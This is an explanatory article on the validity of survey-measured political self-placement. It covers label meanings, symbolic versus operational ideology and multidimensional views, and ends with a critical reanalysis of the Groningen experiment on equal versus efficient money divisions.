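# Survey-Measured Political Ideology and Its Validity in Incentivised Experiments

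## What ideology questions ask and how a paid choice can test them

Political ideology loosely refers to a person's beliefs about how society and government ought to work. Social scientists usually measure it with a single survey question that asks people to place themselves on a line from left to right, or from liberal to conservative. This self-placement takes a few seconds to collect, and a great deal of research uses it. In economics alone, Laméris, Jong-A-Pin and Wiese (2018), in *An Experimental Test of the Validity of Survey-Measured Political Ideology*, found 18 studies from 2000 onwards that use left-right self-placement to explain something else, from life satisfaction to willingness to go to war. Eleven of them enter the score as a plain number, which treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. The other seven sort people into groups. Both approaches depend on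 the question actually measuring ideology.

There is no record to check an ideological self-placement against, as there is for age or income, so some economists have tried to test it indirectly. They give survey respondents real money to divide, send or invest in an experiment, and look at whether those on the left and right choose differently.

### The standard questions

The words "left" and "right" go back to the seating order of the French National Assembly in 1789, according to documentation of the scale by GESIS, a German social science institute. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes in many countries, open with "In political matters, people talk of 'the left' and 'the right'" and then ask, "How would you place your views on this scale, generally speaking?" Respondents see a row of numbers from 1 ("Left") to 10 ("Right"). Interviewers do not offer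 "don't know" and record it only if the respondent volunteers it. GESIS's *Left-Right Self-Placement* lists a near-identical item in European fieldwork from 1973.

A ten-point scale has no midpoint, since the middle falls between 5 and 6. GESIS considers this an advantage because people with little motivation, or little idea of what the terms mean, can easily default to a midpoint. Many may still choose 5. IHSN's *Left-right political scale (Q240)* (2023), an entry in an international survey catalogue, shows that 34.4% of Australian respondents chose 5 and only 9.8% chose 6. In Britain, where the item in Understanding Society's *left-right political orientation* runs from 0 to 10 and 5 is the midpoint, about 36% chose 5 and another 11% did not know. Some people who choose 5 are convinced centrists and others are unsure or indifferent, and researchers can't distinguish them from this answer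 alone.

American researchers mostly ask about liberals and conservatives instead ("liberal" in the American sense of favouring a larger role for government). The 2024 questionnaire of the American National Election Studies (ANES) introduces the topic with "We hear a lot of talk these days about liberals and conservatives". Respondents then place themselves on a seven-point scale: extremely liberal, liberal, slightly liberal, moderate, slightly conservative, conservative or extremely conservative. They can also answer that they haven't thought much about it. The survey asks anyone who gives that answer or picks the middle which of the two they would call themselves if they had to choose. This lets researchers classify many more respondents, but it puts a label on people who had just declined one.

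GESIS reports that when German respondents answered the left-right question twice in quick succession, their two answers correlated at 0.86. In a German election panel, answers given two years apart correlated at between 0.27 and 0.60. GESIS attributes the lower correlations to real changes in political attitudes. That is possible, but a correlation of 0.27 would mean a lot of change in something that researchers often treat as a basic outlook.

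### Labels and policies

A self-placement might reflect symbolic ideology, the political label a person identifies with, or operational ideology, the position that a person's preferences on concrete policies add up to. To measure operational ideology, researchers ask about policies without using the labels. ANES interviewers, for instance, ask people to place themselves between many fewer government services and many more, between a government health insurance plan and private ones, and between a government that ensures jobs and living standards and one that lets each person get ahead on their own. Analysts then score all the answers in the same direction and combine them.

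The ideological label people choose (symbolic ideology) often conflicts with their policy views (operational ideology). Ellis and Stimson (2009), in *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate*, estimate that up to a third of Americans have such a conflict, depending on the measure. The American public as a whole leans towards redistribution and an active government on policy, but towards "conservative" as a label. This matters for paid experiments because a game about dividing income bears on what people want done with income, while the survey question asks for a label. Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, complain that researchers tend to enter self-placement into their regressions as "ideology" without specifying whether they mean symbolic or operational ideology.

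### Why free answers are in doubt

Laméris and colleagues list inattention, social desirability, self-serving bias and strategic motives among the things that can distort a survey answer. Inattention is perhaps the most common. A respondent on the thirtieth question of a long survey loses nothing by ticking 5 without thinking. Social desirability means adjusting an answer towards what sounds respectable. Drawing on earlier research, Yeung and Quek write that Americans find the labels "moderate" and "conservative" more attractive than "liberal", which has bad connotations that may put off people whose policy views are liberal.

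People may also choose an ideological label because they enjoy expressing an identity. *Ideological Labels in America* (Claassen, Tucker and Smith) applies to these labels a point from social psychology, that people become attached to the groups they count themselves in and may draw esteem from them. Ticking "extremely conservative" can then feel good in the way that wearing a team's shirt does. It is also free, and may tell an observer little about what the respondent would give up for anyone else.

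In an experiment, an incentivised choice determines, with certainty or with a known probability, what real people earn. Suppose someone who calls herself left-wing can take €10 and leave two strangers with unequal pay, or take €9 and have all three earn the same. Choosing equality costs her a euro. If she isn't paying attention, she may lose money, and if she professes to value equality only to show which side she is on, she has a reason to keep the euro.

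Payment does not remove the other motives, though. People also give money away to look decent in front of an experimenter or to live up to the identity they claimed in the survey, and giving up one euro costs them little. Anonymity reduces the first motive much more than the second. In some designs the choice does not affect the chooser's own pay, so the only incentive is that real strangers gain or lose money.

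### Two kinds of validity

A measure has predictive validity to the degree that it predicts the behaviour it should predict in theory. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the procedure as giving the test, later obtaining an independent measure of the outcome, and computing the correlation between the two. A left-right question in September followed by a paid game in October fits this pattern.

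Convergent validity is the degree to which two measures meant to capture the same thing agree. The term comes from Campbell and Fiske's (1959) *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two methods are unlike each other. GESIS reports, for example, that German self-placements correlate at 0.53 with liking for the centre-right CDU and at −0.32 with liking for the left-wing party Die Linke. These correlations offer some support for the self-placement measure, but all of the answers come from unpaid surveys of the same people, and a wish to side with one camp would move them all together. Games played for money are useful largely because they differ much more from a survey question.

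When a survey answer and a paid choice disagree, either one may be at fault, because the game is also a measure. Hardly anyone cares how three students split fifteen euros; the split interests researchers because it is supposed to reveal a preference. Some tests can fairly be judged against an outcome that matters in itself. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks to learn how well they would do the job. In another, psychologists check a sign of "compulsive rigidity" in a drawing test against a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist turns out to have rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because he straightened a desk blotter. There is no obvious reason to trust that rating more than the drawing test.

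### The chain from label to choice

Take a woman who places herself at 2 on the ten-point scale. A researcher who predicts that she will choose equal pay in an experiment, and who means to judge the survey question by the result, relies on three assumptions:

1. The label implies a preference. Someone at 2 values equality of income more than someone at 8 does.
2. The preference implies a choice in the game. She values equality enough, and thinks it relevant enough to a small sum in a laboratory, to pick the equal division on the terms offered.
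3. The game captures that preference. People pick the equal division because they value equality, and not because they misread the screen or want to please the experimenter.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. She may have put herself at 2 because of her views on abortion and the church, without having a strong opinion about incomes. She may want higher taxes on the rich but see nothing wrong with uneven pay in a game, especially if the players earned it. Entitlement, the sense that money is deserved because it was earned rather than received by luck, can override a general taste for equality. Economists commonly assume that left and right differ over how far success comes from effort or from luck. The game may also be so confusing, or so easy to play for the experimenter's approval, that choices in it reflect little of anyone's views on equality.

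When left and right choose alike despite a predicted difference, the result alone doesn't show why. Cronbach and Meehl wrote of such failed predictions that "any link in the chain may be wrong": the test may not measure the trait, the theory behind the prediction may be mistaken, or the experiment may have tested that theory poorly. They still thought that a test's inventor who simply blames the theory is on the way to delusion, and that if a negative result is sound, people should not use the test in practice until further work explains the result.

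A null result can also appear even when every link holds, because one survey answer and one choice are both noisy and a small sample may miss a real connection. A positive result can mislead too. Laméris and colleagues point out that earlier studies found economics students lean to the right and favour efficiency more than others do, so a sample with many of them could show a link between label and choice that comes from their field of study. A link that appears across several quite different situations is harder to attribute to other causes, which is one reason to look at more than one game.

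### The games

Studies in this literature rely mainly on three games. In the dictator game, one player receives money, for example €10, and decides how much to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say in the decision. A purely selfish player gives nothing, so researchers interpret a gift as concern for the other person.

In the trust game, the first player can send any part of a €10 stake to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust, though it also reflects willingness to take risks, and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

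In the public goods game, several players each decide how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Suppose four players have €10 each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If they all contribute everything, each ends up with €20. If one player keeps his €10 while the other three contribute theirs, he ends up with €25 and they get €15 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns more by keeping his money, but the group as a whole earns less.

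Trust and cooperation are not obviously left-wing or right-wing, so two of these games have a weak link to ideology. The dictator game seems closer to politics, but it sets generosity against self-interest. Because the giver loses every euro given and the total never changes, the game does not show whether people think a more equal division is worth a smaller total. Distribution experiments test this directly by having people choose between a few fixed divisions, which forces a trade-off they could avoid if they were free to decide how much to give.

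### Equality against efficiency

In one simple choice that Laméris and colleagues used, a decision-maker sets the pay of three people, himself and two receivers. He can give 5 to each, for a total of 15, or he can give 9 to one receiver, 3 to the other and 5 to himself, for a total of 17. His own pay is 5 in both cases, so he has no selfish reason to prefer either. The second option is "efficient" only in the sense that its total is larger, and it gives one receiver 2 less than the equal split does.

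This equality-efficiency choice can be treated as the economic core of left and right because redistribution involves the same trade-off. Taxes and benefits even out incomes, but they may also weaken the reasons to work and invest, and so shrink the total. A large part of the argument between the economic left and right is about how much of the total a society should give up for a more even division, and Laméris and colleagues, following the psychologist John Jost, place this trade-off at the core of the divide. The fit is imperfect even on economic questions. Many people on the left doubt that equality reduces the total much, and many on the right object to redistribution because they think people have a right to what they earn, whatever happens to the total. The game also doesn't separate a preference for equality from a wish to help whoever has least, since either would lead someone to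 choose 5, 5, 5. Laméris and colleagues accepted this deliberately because they did not need to know why someone preferred equality.

Such a game does not measure social and cultural ideology. A choice between 15 and 17 has nothing to do with abortion, immigration, religion or the nation, which for many people are what the labels are about. In Germany, according to GESIS, a right-wing orientation suggests a hierarchical, conservative and nationalistic attitude. The omission matters because economic and cultural views correlate at only 0.21 to 0.36 in the American studies that Claassen and colleagues review, so a measure of one cannot stand in for the other. A voter who calls himself right-wing because of immigration and then splits the money evenly has not contradicted his survey answer, but his choice still counts as evidence against the survey question.

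## What people mean when they place themselves on the left or right

How much researchers can infer from a self-placement depends on how closely people's labels match their policy views. Researchers can investigate this by asking survey respondents what the labels mean to them, or by comparing the label respondents pick with what they want the government to do.

### What the words bring to mind

In 2008, interviewers for ALLBUS, a general social survey of Germany, asked people to place themselves on a row of ten boxes running from left to right. Immediately afterwards, they asked, "Would you please tell me what you associate with the term 'left'?" and the same question about "right", in random order, and wrote down the answers word for word. *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?* (Bauer, Barberá and colleagues, 2017) analyses the data, which cover 3,469 people.

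About a fifth of respondents gave no association for either "left" or "right" or said they didn't know. Their average position was 5.6, compared with about 5 for the rest, and their positions varied less. Bauer and colleagues assume that these people had no clear idea what the terms meant, since most respondents like to please an interviewer and would answer if they could. Some may have been tired, as an open question takes more effort than pointing at a box.

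Bauer and colleagues sorted the other answers with a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to appear in the same answers. The model treats each answer as a mixture of topics and estimates the share of each. Researchers have to choose the number of topics, so four raters compared several versions and settled on four topics for each word. Bauer and colleagues then assigned each respondent to the topic that best matched his or her answer.

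| Word | Topic | Typical answers | Average self-placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Values | justice, equality, freedom | 4.06 |
| Left | Policies | redistribution, social | 4.89 |
| Left | Ideologies | communism, socialism | 5.36 |
| Left | Parties | SPD, PDS, Greens | 5.38 |
| Right | Xenophobia | xenophobia, violence, intolerance | 4.55 |
| Right | Right-wing extremists | Nazis, neo-Nazis | 4.90 |
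| Right | Ideologies | conservative, National Socialism, order | 5.00 |
| Right | Parties | NPD, CDU, CSU | 5.26 |

People who thought of values when they heard "left" placed themselves about 1.3 points further left than people who thought of parties or of communism. The gaps were even larger between people who used particular words, although some of the averages below are based on as few as five people. The average position was 2.1 among people who used "humanity" to explain "left" and 6.8 among those who used "promises". For "right", it was 3.2 among people who mentioned brutality and 7.1 among people who mentioned justice.

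Bauer and colleagues suspect that what people associate with "left" and "right" affects where they place themselves. A German who wants somewhat higher taxes and better pensions may put herself well to the left if "left" makes her think of the Social Democrats. If it makes her think of communism, she may put herself closer to the middle because she is moderate by comparison, though her views are the same. People's political positions could also shape their associations, with people choosing kind words for their own side and unkind ones for the other. In *Mapping left-right associations*, Warode (2025) bases a model of German election candidates' answers on this distinction between a person's own side and the side they oppose.

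To allow for this, Bauer and colleagues compared people with the same party preference, education, income and several other characteristics. The differences shrank but mostly remained. The researchers also split the sample into four groups by what people associated with "right". Within these groups, respondents who linked "left" to ideologies still placed themselves between 0.17 and 0.90 points further right than those who linked it to values, though the smallest gap could easily be due to chance. Party preference is only a rough stand-in for someone's views, so kind and unkind words may still account for part of the remaining differences.

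In the same regressions, supporters of Die Linke placed themselves 2.5 to 3.1 points to the left of CDU supporters. This much larger gap means that self-placement is still a good indicator of which party someone supports, so a pollster who only wants to predict votes has little reason to stop using it. Comparisons between social groups are less reliable, because groups associate different things with "left" and "right". East Germans were more likely than West Germans to link "left" to values, and "right" to xenophobia or extremists. A difference of a few tenths of a point between East and West could therefore reflect different understandings of the words, even if people in both want the same policies.

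### Taking the labels out of the question

Yeung and Quek ran an experiment to test how the words "liberal" and "conservative" affect where people place themselves. In March 2022 they surveyed 3,828 Americans online, using quotas to match the national population, and randomly gave each person one of three questions. About half got the standard ANES question. A second group first read textbook definitions, in which liberals want the government to play an active role in social change and in economic and social matters, while conservatives want it to uphold traditional values and intervene as little as possible. The third group read the same descriptions, but attributed to "some people" and "other people" instead of liberals and conservatives. All three groups answered on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more conservative.

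| Version | Definitions | Labels | Average answer | Correlation with party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | No | Yes | 4.12 | 0.58 |
| Definitions added | Yes | Yes | 4.02 | 0.56 |
| Labels removed | Yes | No | 4.08 | 0.26 |

Adding definitions made fewer people choose the middle, but ideology correlated with party about as strongly as before. Removing the labels more than halved that correlation. The share of Democrats who chose one of the three liberal positions fell from 53% to 40%, and the share of Republicans who chose a conservative position fell from 71% to 49%. The two parties' supporters moved in opposite directions, so the overall average hardly changed.

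Later in the survey, Yeung and Quek also put the standard question to the people who had answered the label-free version. Democrats and Republicans were 2.12 points apart on the standard question and 1.04 apart on the label-free version.

The label-free question has problems of its own, so its results don't establish that half of the ideological gap between the parties is only about labels. The question ties a wish for traditional values to a wish for small government, so a pensioner who wants both traditional values and generous public pensions has no good place on the scale and may well pick the middle. Yeung and Quek found that the label-free answers matched people's views on the government's responsibilities better than the standard answers did, but matched their views on fiscal policy worse. They don't claim that the lower correlation with party is more accurate.

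They also tested whether people know the textbook meanings. Respondents in the first and third groups read four beliefs, such as that the government should play a strong role in the economy, and said whether each defined a liberal, a conservative or neither. The average score was 1.94 out of 4, and only 18% got all four right. Some of the marking is debatable, since the test counts the belief that a powerful government threatens citizens' freedom as conservative, and plenty of liberals would agree with it. Still, people who called themselves moderate scored just 1.30, against 2.31 for everyone else. Some of them may say "moderate" to mean that they don't know. Black respondents and women also scored lower than others, partly because they chose "don't know" more often.

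This is a problem for researchers who use self-placement to measure operational ideology. It also weakens the common argument that the high correlation between self-placement and party shows that Americans have sorted themselves into parties by policy. Research on symbolic ideology is much less affected, because measuring how attached Americans are to the word "conservative" requires using that word in the question.

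### Education and views on inequality

Rockey (2009), in *Who is Left-wing and Who Just Thinks They Are?*, a University of Leicester working paper revised in 2014, compared people's self-placement with their answers to a second ten-point question. The data came from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed over 280,000 people in more than 80 countries. The second question runs from "Incomes should be made more equal" to "We need larger income differences as ...", which is about as close as a survey question gets to the equality-efficiency choice in paid experiments. Rockey found a mismatch that runs in one direction, whereas random differences in how people understood the labels would largely cancel out in a big sample.

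Better-educated people placed themselves further to the left but were more in favour of income differences. People with higher incomes leaned right on both questions. The education effects are small. Among the 136,046 people in the main analysis, each step up in education was associated with a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations towards favouring larger income differences and about 0.02 towards the left on self-placement. Rockey warns against comparing the sizes of the two effects, so the finding is that they run in opposite directions.

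The pattern also appeared with some other questions. One describes two secretaries of the same age who do practically the same job, but the quicker and more reliable one earns considerably more. Better-educated respondents were more likely to think this fair. They were also less keen on state ownership of industry. But education made no difference to views on whether hard work brings success.

In a further test, Rockey followed groups of people defined by country, sex and decade of birth across survey waves. More education was still associated with favouring larger income differences. The evidence that it also shifted self-placement to the left was weaker, because that result was no longer statistically significant when Rockey estimated the uncertainty more cautiously, using bootstrapping.

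Rockey suggests that educated people may compare themselves with different peers, or have a different idea of the range of possible views. Another possibility comes from the German survey, where the better educated also placed themselves further left, by 0.29 points for each of two steps in education, and were more likely to associate "left" with values. When Bauer and colleagues took account of what people associated with "left", the education effect fell to 0.20. People who think the left stands for justice and equal rights can place themselves on the left without wanting pay to be more equal. This is only a guess about Rockey's result, since nobody asked his respondents what the words meant to them.

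The discrepancy matters most when a study compares people with different amounts of schooling. If graduates place themselves further left than people who left school at 16, they don't necessarily want more redistribution, and on Rockey's evidence they probably want slightly less. Comparisons among people with similar education are safer. Rockey advises keeping the scale and adjusting for demographic characteristics.

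### Four dimensions instead of one

One number is also a poor summary if political views vary along more than one dimension. Laméris and Jong-A-Pin (2025) point out in *Political ideology* that most research in public choice, the economic study of politics, treats ideology as a single dimension. *On the measurement of voter ideology* (Laméris, Jong-A-Pin and Garretsen, 2018) tested this assumption in the Netherlands using factor analysis, which identifies sets of statements that people tend to answer in a similar way and treats each set as a sign of one underlying attitude.

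They described the method and results for Dutch readers in *Kiezersvoorkeuren* (2017). A panel of 2,453 people gave their views on 40 political, social and economic statements. The researchers ran the analysis on a random part of the data without fixing the number of dimensions in advance, then checked the result on the rest. They found four:

- **Economic equality:** support for redistribution, social security and strong unions.
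- **Markets:** support for small government, deregulation and competition in areas such as health care.
- **Personal freedom:** support for individual autonomy and equal treatment, as opposed to social conservatism.
- **Populism:** support for closed borders, national sovereignty and putting the will of the people before the establishment.

Dutch voters combined views on equality and markets in every possible way, although a simple left-right view puts wanting equality and wanting markets at opposite ends of one scale. Supporters of the Labour party (PvdA) favoured both redistribution and markets. Supporters of two Protestant parties, the SGP and the ChristenUnie, disliked both. Only four of the eleven largest parties had voters whose economic views roughly fitted the left-right scale.

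Supporters of the PVV, an anti-immigration party, placed themselves on the right, but their economic preferences resembled those of supporters of the Socialist Party and the Greens. Their social conservatism and populism set them apart. If they chose to divide money equally in a paid experiment, their score on the economic equality dimension, which includes statements that weigh equal incomes against growth, should predict that choice better than their self-placement.

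The finding of four dimensions depends partly on the questionnaire, because factor analysis can only find dimensions among the statements that researchers include. Ten items on the environment might well have produced a fifth. Self-placement still put the parties' voters in roughly the expected order, from the Greens and Labour on the left to the VVD, PVV and SGP on the right. It remains adequate for describing how the parties line up, but is worse at explaining who holds which views. In the 2018 paper, personal characteristics related quite differently to the four dimensions, and most of those differences didn't show up on the single scale.

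### The case for a single scale

Rockey defends the scale despite finding the education discrepancy. Self-placement and views on income differences correlated at only 0.11 across the World Values Survey, so one accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. But when Rockey estimated the relationship separately for groups defined by country, sex and decade of birth, it was positive in about 88% of them. Rockey concludes that left and right have a broadly consistent meaning across countries and generations. The evidence supports a consistent direction, but the correlation is too weak to help much in guessing what any one person thinks about incomes.

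Recent American evidence is much more favourable. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, surveyed 508 people in May 2024, after a pilot with 296. Participants placed themselves on a fine-grained slider from −50 (liberal) to 50 (conservative), then said how strongly they agreed with ten statements on subjects such as abortion, military spending, wealth inequality and help for the poor. Self-placement accounted for about 61% of the variation in their average policy position. It was also steady, moving by about 5 points on average when people placed themselves again at the end of the survey.

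The policy answers were more moderate than the labels, and somewhat more liberal. On the best-fit line, a person who chose "very conservative" (32 on the slider) would average about 9 on the policy statements, while one who chose "very liberal" (−32) would average about −25. In a later version, *A Political Spectrograph* (2026), the researchers calculate that random error in self-placement explains almost none of this moderation, which they regard as real. That may be right, but the two sliders don't share a unit. A "very conservative" person needn't "strongly agree" with every conservative statement, so the order of people on the two measures is easier to trust than the distance between them.

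Sabin-Miller and colleagues also tested whether liberals and conservatives read the scale the same way. Each participant rated 30 statements from a pool of 68 as more liberal or more conservative. Individual ratings of the same statement varied a lot, with a typical standard deviation of about 20 points, but liberals and conservatives gave similar ratings on average. Telling participants that a Democrat or a Republican had made a statement shifted the ratings by only about 3 points, whereas ratings of liberal or conservative statements differed from those of centrist ones by more than 20.

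This seems to contradict Yeung and Quek, whose respondents did badly on definitions. Sabin-Miller and colleagues think the two studies are compatible. In their account, most people don't derive their opinions from liberal or conservative principles. They have learned from politicians which opinions go with which label, and they use the labels to communicate views they hold for other reasons. A person can know that restricting abortion is a conservative position without being able to define conservatism. The same account would explain why the scale works well in the United States, where two parties sort the issues into two sets of positions, and less well in the Netherlands, which has eleven parties. However, both American samples came from online surveys, and people who take many surveys may be unusually good at matching opinions to labels.

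The strong result also depends on averaging the ten statements, which cover both economic and cultural questions, so a label that reflects either will correlate with the total. The pattern was much less clear on single issues. Most people agreed that regulations on corporations are generally good, including many who called themselves conservative on that issue. On wealth inequality and help for the poor, liberals gave similar answers, while conservatives' answers varied widely. In the 2026 version, people in the middle of the scale more often held a mix of liberal and conservative positions than consistently centrist ones.

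For Americans, self-placement is a good summary of a person's overall politics, and researchers can reasonably use it to compare people who lean left with people who lean right. It is a much weaker guide to any one opinion. A game about dividing money is more like Rockey's single question about incomes than an average over ten issues, so self-placement may predict choices in the game only loosely, even among people who understand the labels well.

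## The Groningen experiment on equal and efficient payments

Laméris and colleagues tested whether where people place themselves on the left-right scale predicts whether they choose an equal division of money or a larger total. They ran the experiment in October 2017 with 306 students at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. They concluded that placing oneself on the right predicts choosing the larger total, but only when people have worked for the money they are dividing, and that placing oneself on the left doesn't predict the choice. The result for right-wingers depends on comparing them with centrists. In the main round, right-wingers who had earned their money chose almost the same way as left-wingers.

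### What economists use the scale for

The researchers searched Web of Science, a database of academic journals, using six combinations of terms such as "ideology", "left" and "survey". The searches returned 315 papers, of which 18 economics papers qualified for the review. Fourteen of these used a ten-point scale and four used a five-point one. More papers probably rely on self-placement, because a paper on taxes or happiness can include the scale as a minor variable without mentioning it in the abstract.

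How much the scale's validity matters depends on what researchers take the score to mean. García-Viñuela and others used it to explain why Spanish voters changed their minds during election campaigns, for which it may be enough that the scale tracks party loyalties. Bjørnskov and others used it to measure perceptions of fairness in a study of inequality and happiness. That use is valid only if people on the left and right have different ideas about what is fair, and a paid choice about dividing money is one way to test this.

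### How the experiment worked

Participants first filled in an online survey of 35 questions on varied topics, which made it hard to guess that the researchers were interested in politics. One was the World Values Survey's left-right question. The people whose choices counted answered it an average of 18 days before the experiment, with gaps ranging from 0 to 33 days. Without a delay, someone who had just placed themselves on the left might choose equality to be consistent.

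In the laboratory, participants drew numbers from a bowl to determine their seats and roles. The computer put them in groups of three, each with one chooser and two receivers. This gave 102 choosers, but one hadn't completed the survey, which left 101. The regressions cover 99.

In about half of the sessions, choosers earned their money. They spent ten minutes turning words into numbers, using a table with a number for each letter. The computer compared each chooser with one from another group, and whoever encoded more words got a larger sum to divide. The winners encoded 47 words on average and the losers 33. Receivers did no work and watched a silent film about Ben Feringa, a Nobel Prize winner at the university. In the other sessions, the computer decided at random which choosers got the larger sum. Nobody did the task in those sessions, because the researchers thought that working and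 then having chance settle the outcome might seem unfair and affect what people chose.

Laméris and colleagues compared the two kinds of session to test whether entitlement matters. They predicted that left-wingers would prefer equality when the money came from luck, and that right-wingers would prefer efficiency when they had earned the money.

### The three rounds

The division task comes from Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*. In what they call taxation games, a middle-income person with a fixed payment decides how much a richer and a poorer person get. Laméris and colleagues reduced the options from three to two and had each chooser decide in three rounds. The order of the rounds differed between sessions. Choosers with the larger sum saw these amounts, in experimental units:

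| Round | Division | Receiver A | Chooser | Receiver B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Baseline | Efficient | 18 | 10 | 6 | 34 |
| Costly efficiency | Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Costly efficiency | Efficient | 19 | 9 | 6 | 34 |
| Costly equality | Equal | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| Costly equality | Efficient | 16 | 10 | 5 | 31 |

In the baseline round, the chooser received 10 units under either division. The efficient division gave receiver A 8 units more than the equal division did, and receiver B 4 units less. For choosers with the smaller sum, these gains and losses were half as large.

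In the other two rounds, one of the divisions cost the chooser a unit. These rounds were a check on the baseline, where people might have chosen carelessly because their choice didn't affect their own pay. A unit was a tenth of the chooser's pay if they had the larger sum and a fifth if they had the smaller one.

The monetary cost was low. The computer picked one of the three rounds for payment, and the instructions set the exchange rate at two units to the euro. Giving up a unit therefore meant a one-in-three chance of losing 50 cents, or about 17 cents on average. The paper also reports average earnings of €13, which can't be right at that rate. Even if every chooser had picked the efficient division, the average would have been €8.75, including a show-up fee of €4.50. A rate of one euro per unit would come closer to the reported earnings and would double the average cost to about 33 cents,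 which is still a small amount for most students.

Receivers never learned what their chooser had done, and participants didn't know who was in their group. The instructions avoided the words "equal" and "efficient", but explained that the first division paid everyone the same and the second had a higher total. Participants also answered test questions on both points before starting. Few people are therefore likely to have chosen a division because they had misread the table.

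### What the students chose

About 60% of choosers picked the equal division in the baseline round, and 90% picked it when efficiency cost a unit. When equality cost a unit, most choosers picked the efficient division, but the share who paid for equality was larger than the share who had paid for efficiency.

People do sometimes give up money to make the total larger. In one of Engelmann and Strobel's games, 77% of choosers gave up 22% of their own pay to do so, but both of the other people gained. In Groningen, the larger total always left receiver B worse off.

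Laméris and colleagues counted ideology scores of 1 to 4 as left, 5 and 6 as centre, and 7 or more as right. When they analysed the luck and earned-money sessions together, ideology had no significant effect in any of the three rounds.

In the sessions with luck money, most people in all three groups chose equality in the baseline round, and right-wingers did so slightly more often than left-wingers. In the sessions with earned money, right-wingers split evenly between the two divisions, while more than 80% of centrists chose equality. Left-wingers' choices were much the same as in the luck-money sessions.

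After adjusting for sex and whether participants studied economics, the researchers found that right-wingers with earned money were 28 or 29 percentage points more likely than centrists to choose efficiency, depending on the statistical model. The difference was statistically significant. Left-wingers did not differ reliably from centrists in either kind of session.

### Comparing the left with the right

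One of the models is a linear probability model, which adds up the contributions of different characteristics to the chance that someone chooses efficiency. Leaving out the terms for left-wingers, sex and field of study, it looks like this:

P(efficient) = a + b × Right + c × Earned + d × (Right × Earned)

"Right" is 1 for right-wingers and 0 for others, and "Earned" is 1 in the earned-money sessions and 0 in the luck sessions. *a* is the chance for a centrist with luck money, and *c* is how much that chance changes when centrists earn their money. The gap between right-wingers and centrists is *b* with luck money and *b + d* with earned money. In the baseline round, *b* was −0.257 and *d* was 0.536, which sum to 0.279, the 28-point effect.

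The paper reports only gaps relative to centrists, but its coefficients are enough to calculate the chance of choosing efficiency in each group. These are the results for a man who doesn't study economics:

| Self-placement | Luck money | Earned money | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 45.9% | 53.1% | +7.2 |
| Centre | 55.6% | 28.5% | −27.1 |
| Right | 29.9% | 56.4% | +26.5 |

The percentages are 24 points lower for women and about 13 points higher for economics students, but the model uses the same gaps between the political groups for everyone.

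With earned money, right-wingers were only about 3 percentage points more likely than left-wingers to choose efficiency, and both groups chose it far more often than centrists. The difference from centrists is statistically significant for right-wingers (0.279, standard error 0.136) but not for left-wingers (0.245, standard error 0.166). The two estimates are so close that this is very weak evidence that one side of the scale has predictive validity and the other has none. In theory, left-wingers should also have chosen efficiency less often than centrists.

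The coefficient *d* measures how much the gap between right-wingers and centrists changed when participants had earned the money. Laméris and colleagues interpret it as a change in right-wingers' behaviour, but half of it came from centrists moving towards equality. Nobody had predicted that centrists would move at all. If their move was due to chance, the effect of right-wing ideology is probably much smaller than 28 points.

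The advantage of using centrists as the reference group is that the left and the right can differ from the middle by different amounts. But people who choose 5 or 6 are a mixed group, and it isn't clear what they should do with money they have earned. The obvious way to test whether a left-right scale separates the left from the right is to compare those two groups directly.

Most of the reviewed papers enter ideology as a single number, which assumes that its effect is linear from 1 to 10. In the Groningen data with earned money, a straight line through the three groups would be almost flat, with right-wingers about 3 points more likely than left-wingers to choose efficiency. With luck money, the line would slope the wrong way, with right-wingers about 16 points less likely to do so. A researcher using this method would therefore have found almost no sign of the effect that Laméris and colleagues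 report.

### When a choice cost money

The costly-equality round is better evidence that the scale works. With earned money, right-wingers were 32 percentage points more likely than centrists to choose efficiency, and left-wingers were 10 points more likely. Right-wingers were therefore about 22 points more likely than left-wingers to choose it, as one would expect. The same calculation as before gives a 61% chance of choosing efficiency for left-wingers, 51% for centrists and 83% for right-wingers.

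However, the efficient division in this round also paid the chooser one unit more. Right-wingers may have chosen it because they cared less about equality, cared more about the total, or wanted the extra unit. The researchers describe the round as a sign that their baseline result holds when money is at stake. The gap between right-wingers and centrists was similar, but the same people made both choices, so the round doesn't independently confirm the result.

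Choosing efficiency in the costly-efficiency round meant losing a unit, so selfishness can't explain it. In the earned-money sessions, every left-winger and centrist chose equality, and only right-wingers gave up a unit for the larger total. This is the only earned-money result in which the left and the centre both behaved as expected under a simple left-right account. But only about ten of the 101 choosers picked efficiency in this round, even counting the luck sessions.

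Laméris and colleagues left the round out of their regressions because in two groups everyone made the same choice. This is a real problem for the probit model, their alternative to the linear one, because a probit has no finite best estimate for such a group. They did find an association between ideology and choice with a chi-square test, but that test is unreliable when so few people choose one of the options. An exact test, which works with small counts, would have been more informative.

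### A small and unusual group of students

Dividing the 101 choosers by three political positions and two kinds of session gives six groups averaging about 17 people. In a group of that size, one person choosing differently changes the result by about 6 percentage points. Right-wingers with earned money were an estimated 28 points more likely than centrists to choose efficiency. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 1 to 55 points, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

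The effect of sex also differed between rounds. In the baseline round, women were 24 points less likely than men to choose efficiency, an effect almost as large as that of right-wing ideology. In the costly-equality round, the difference was practically zero. Women may have been less willing to pay for equality than to choose it for free, but with a sample this small, the change could also be due to chance.

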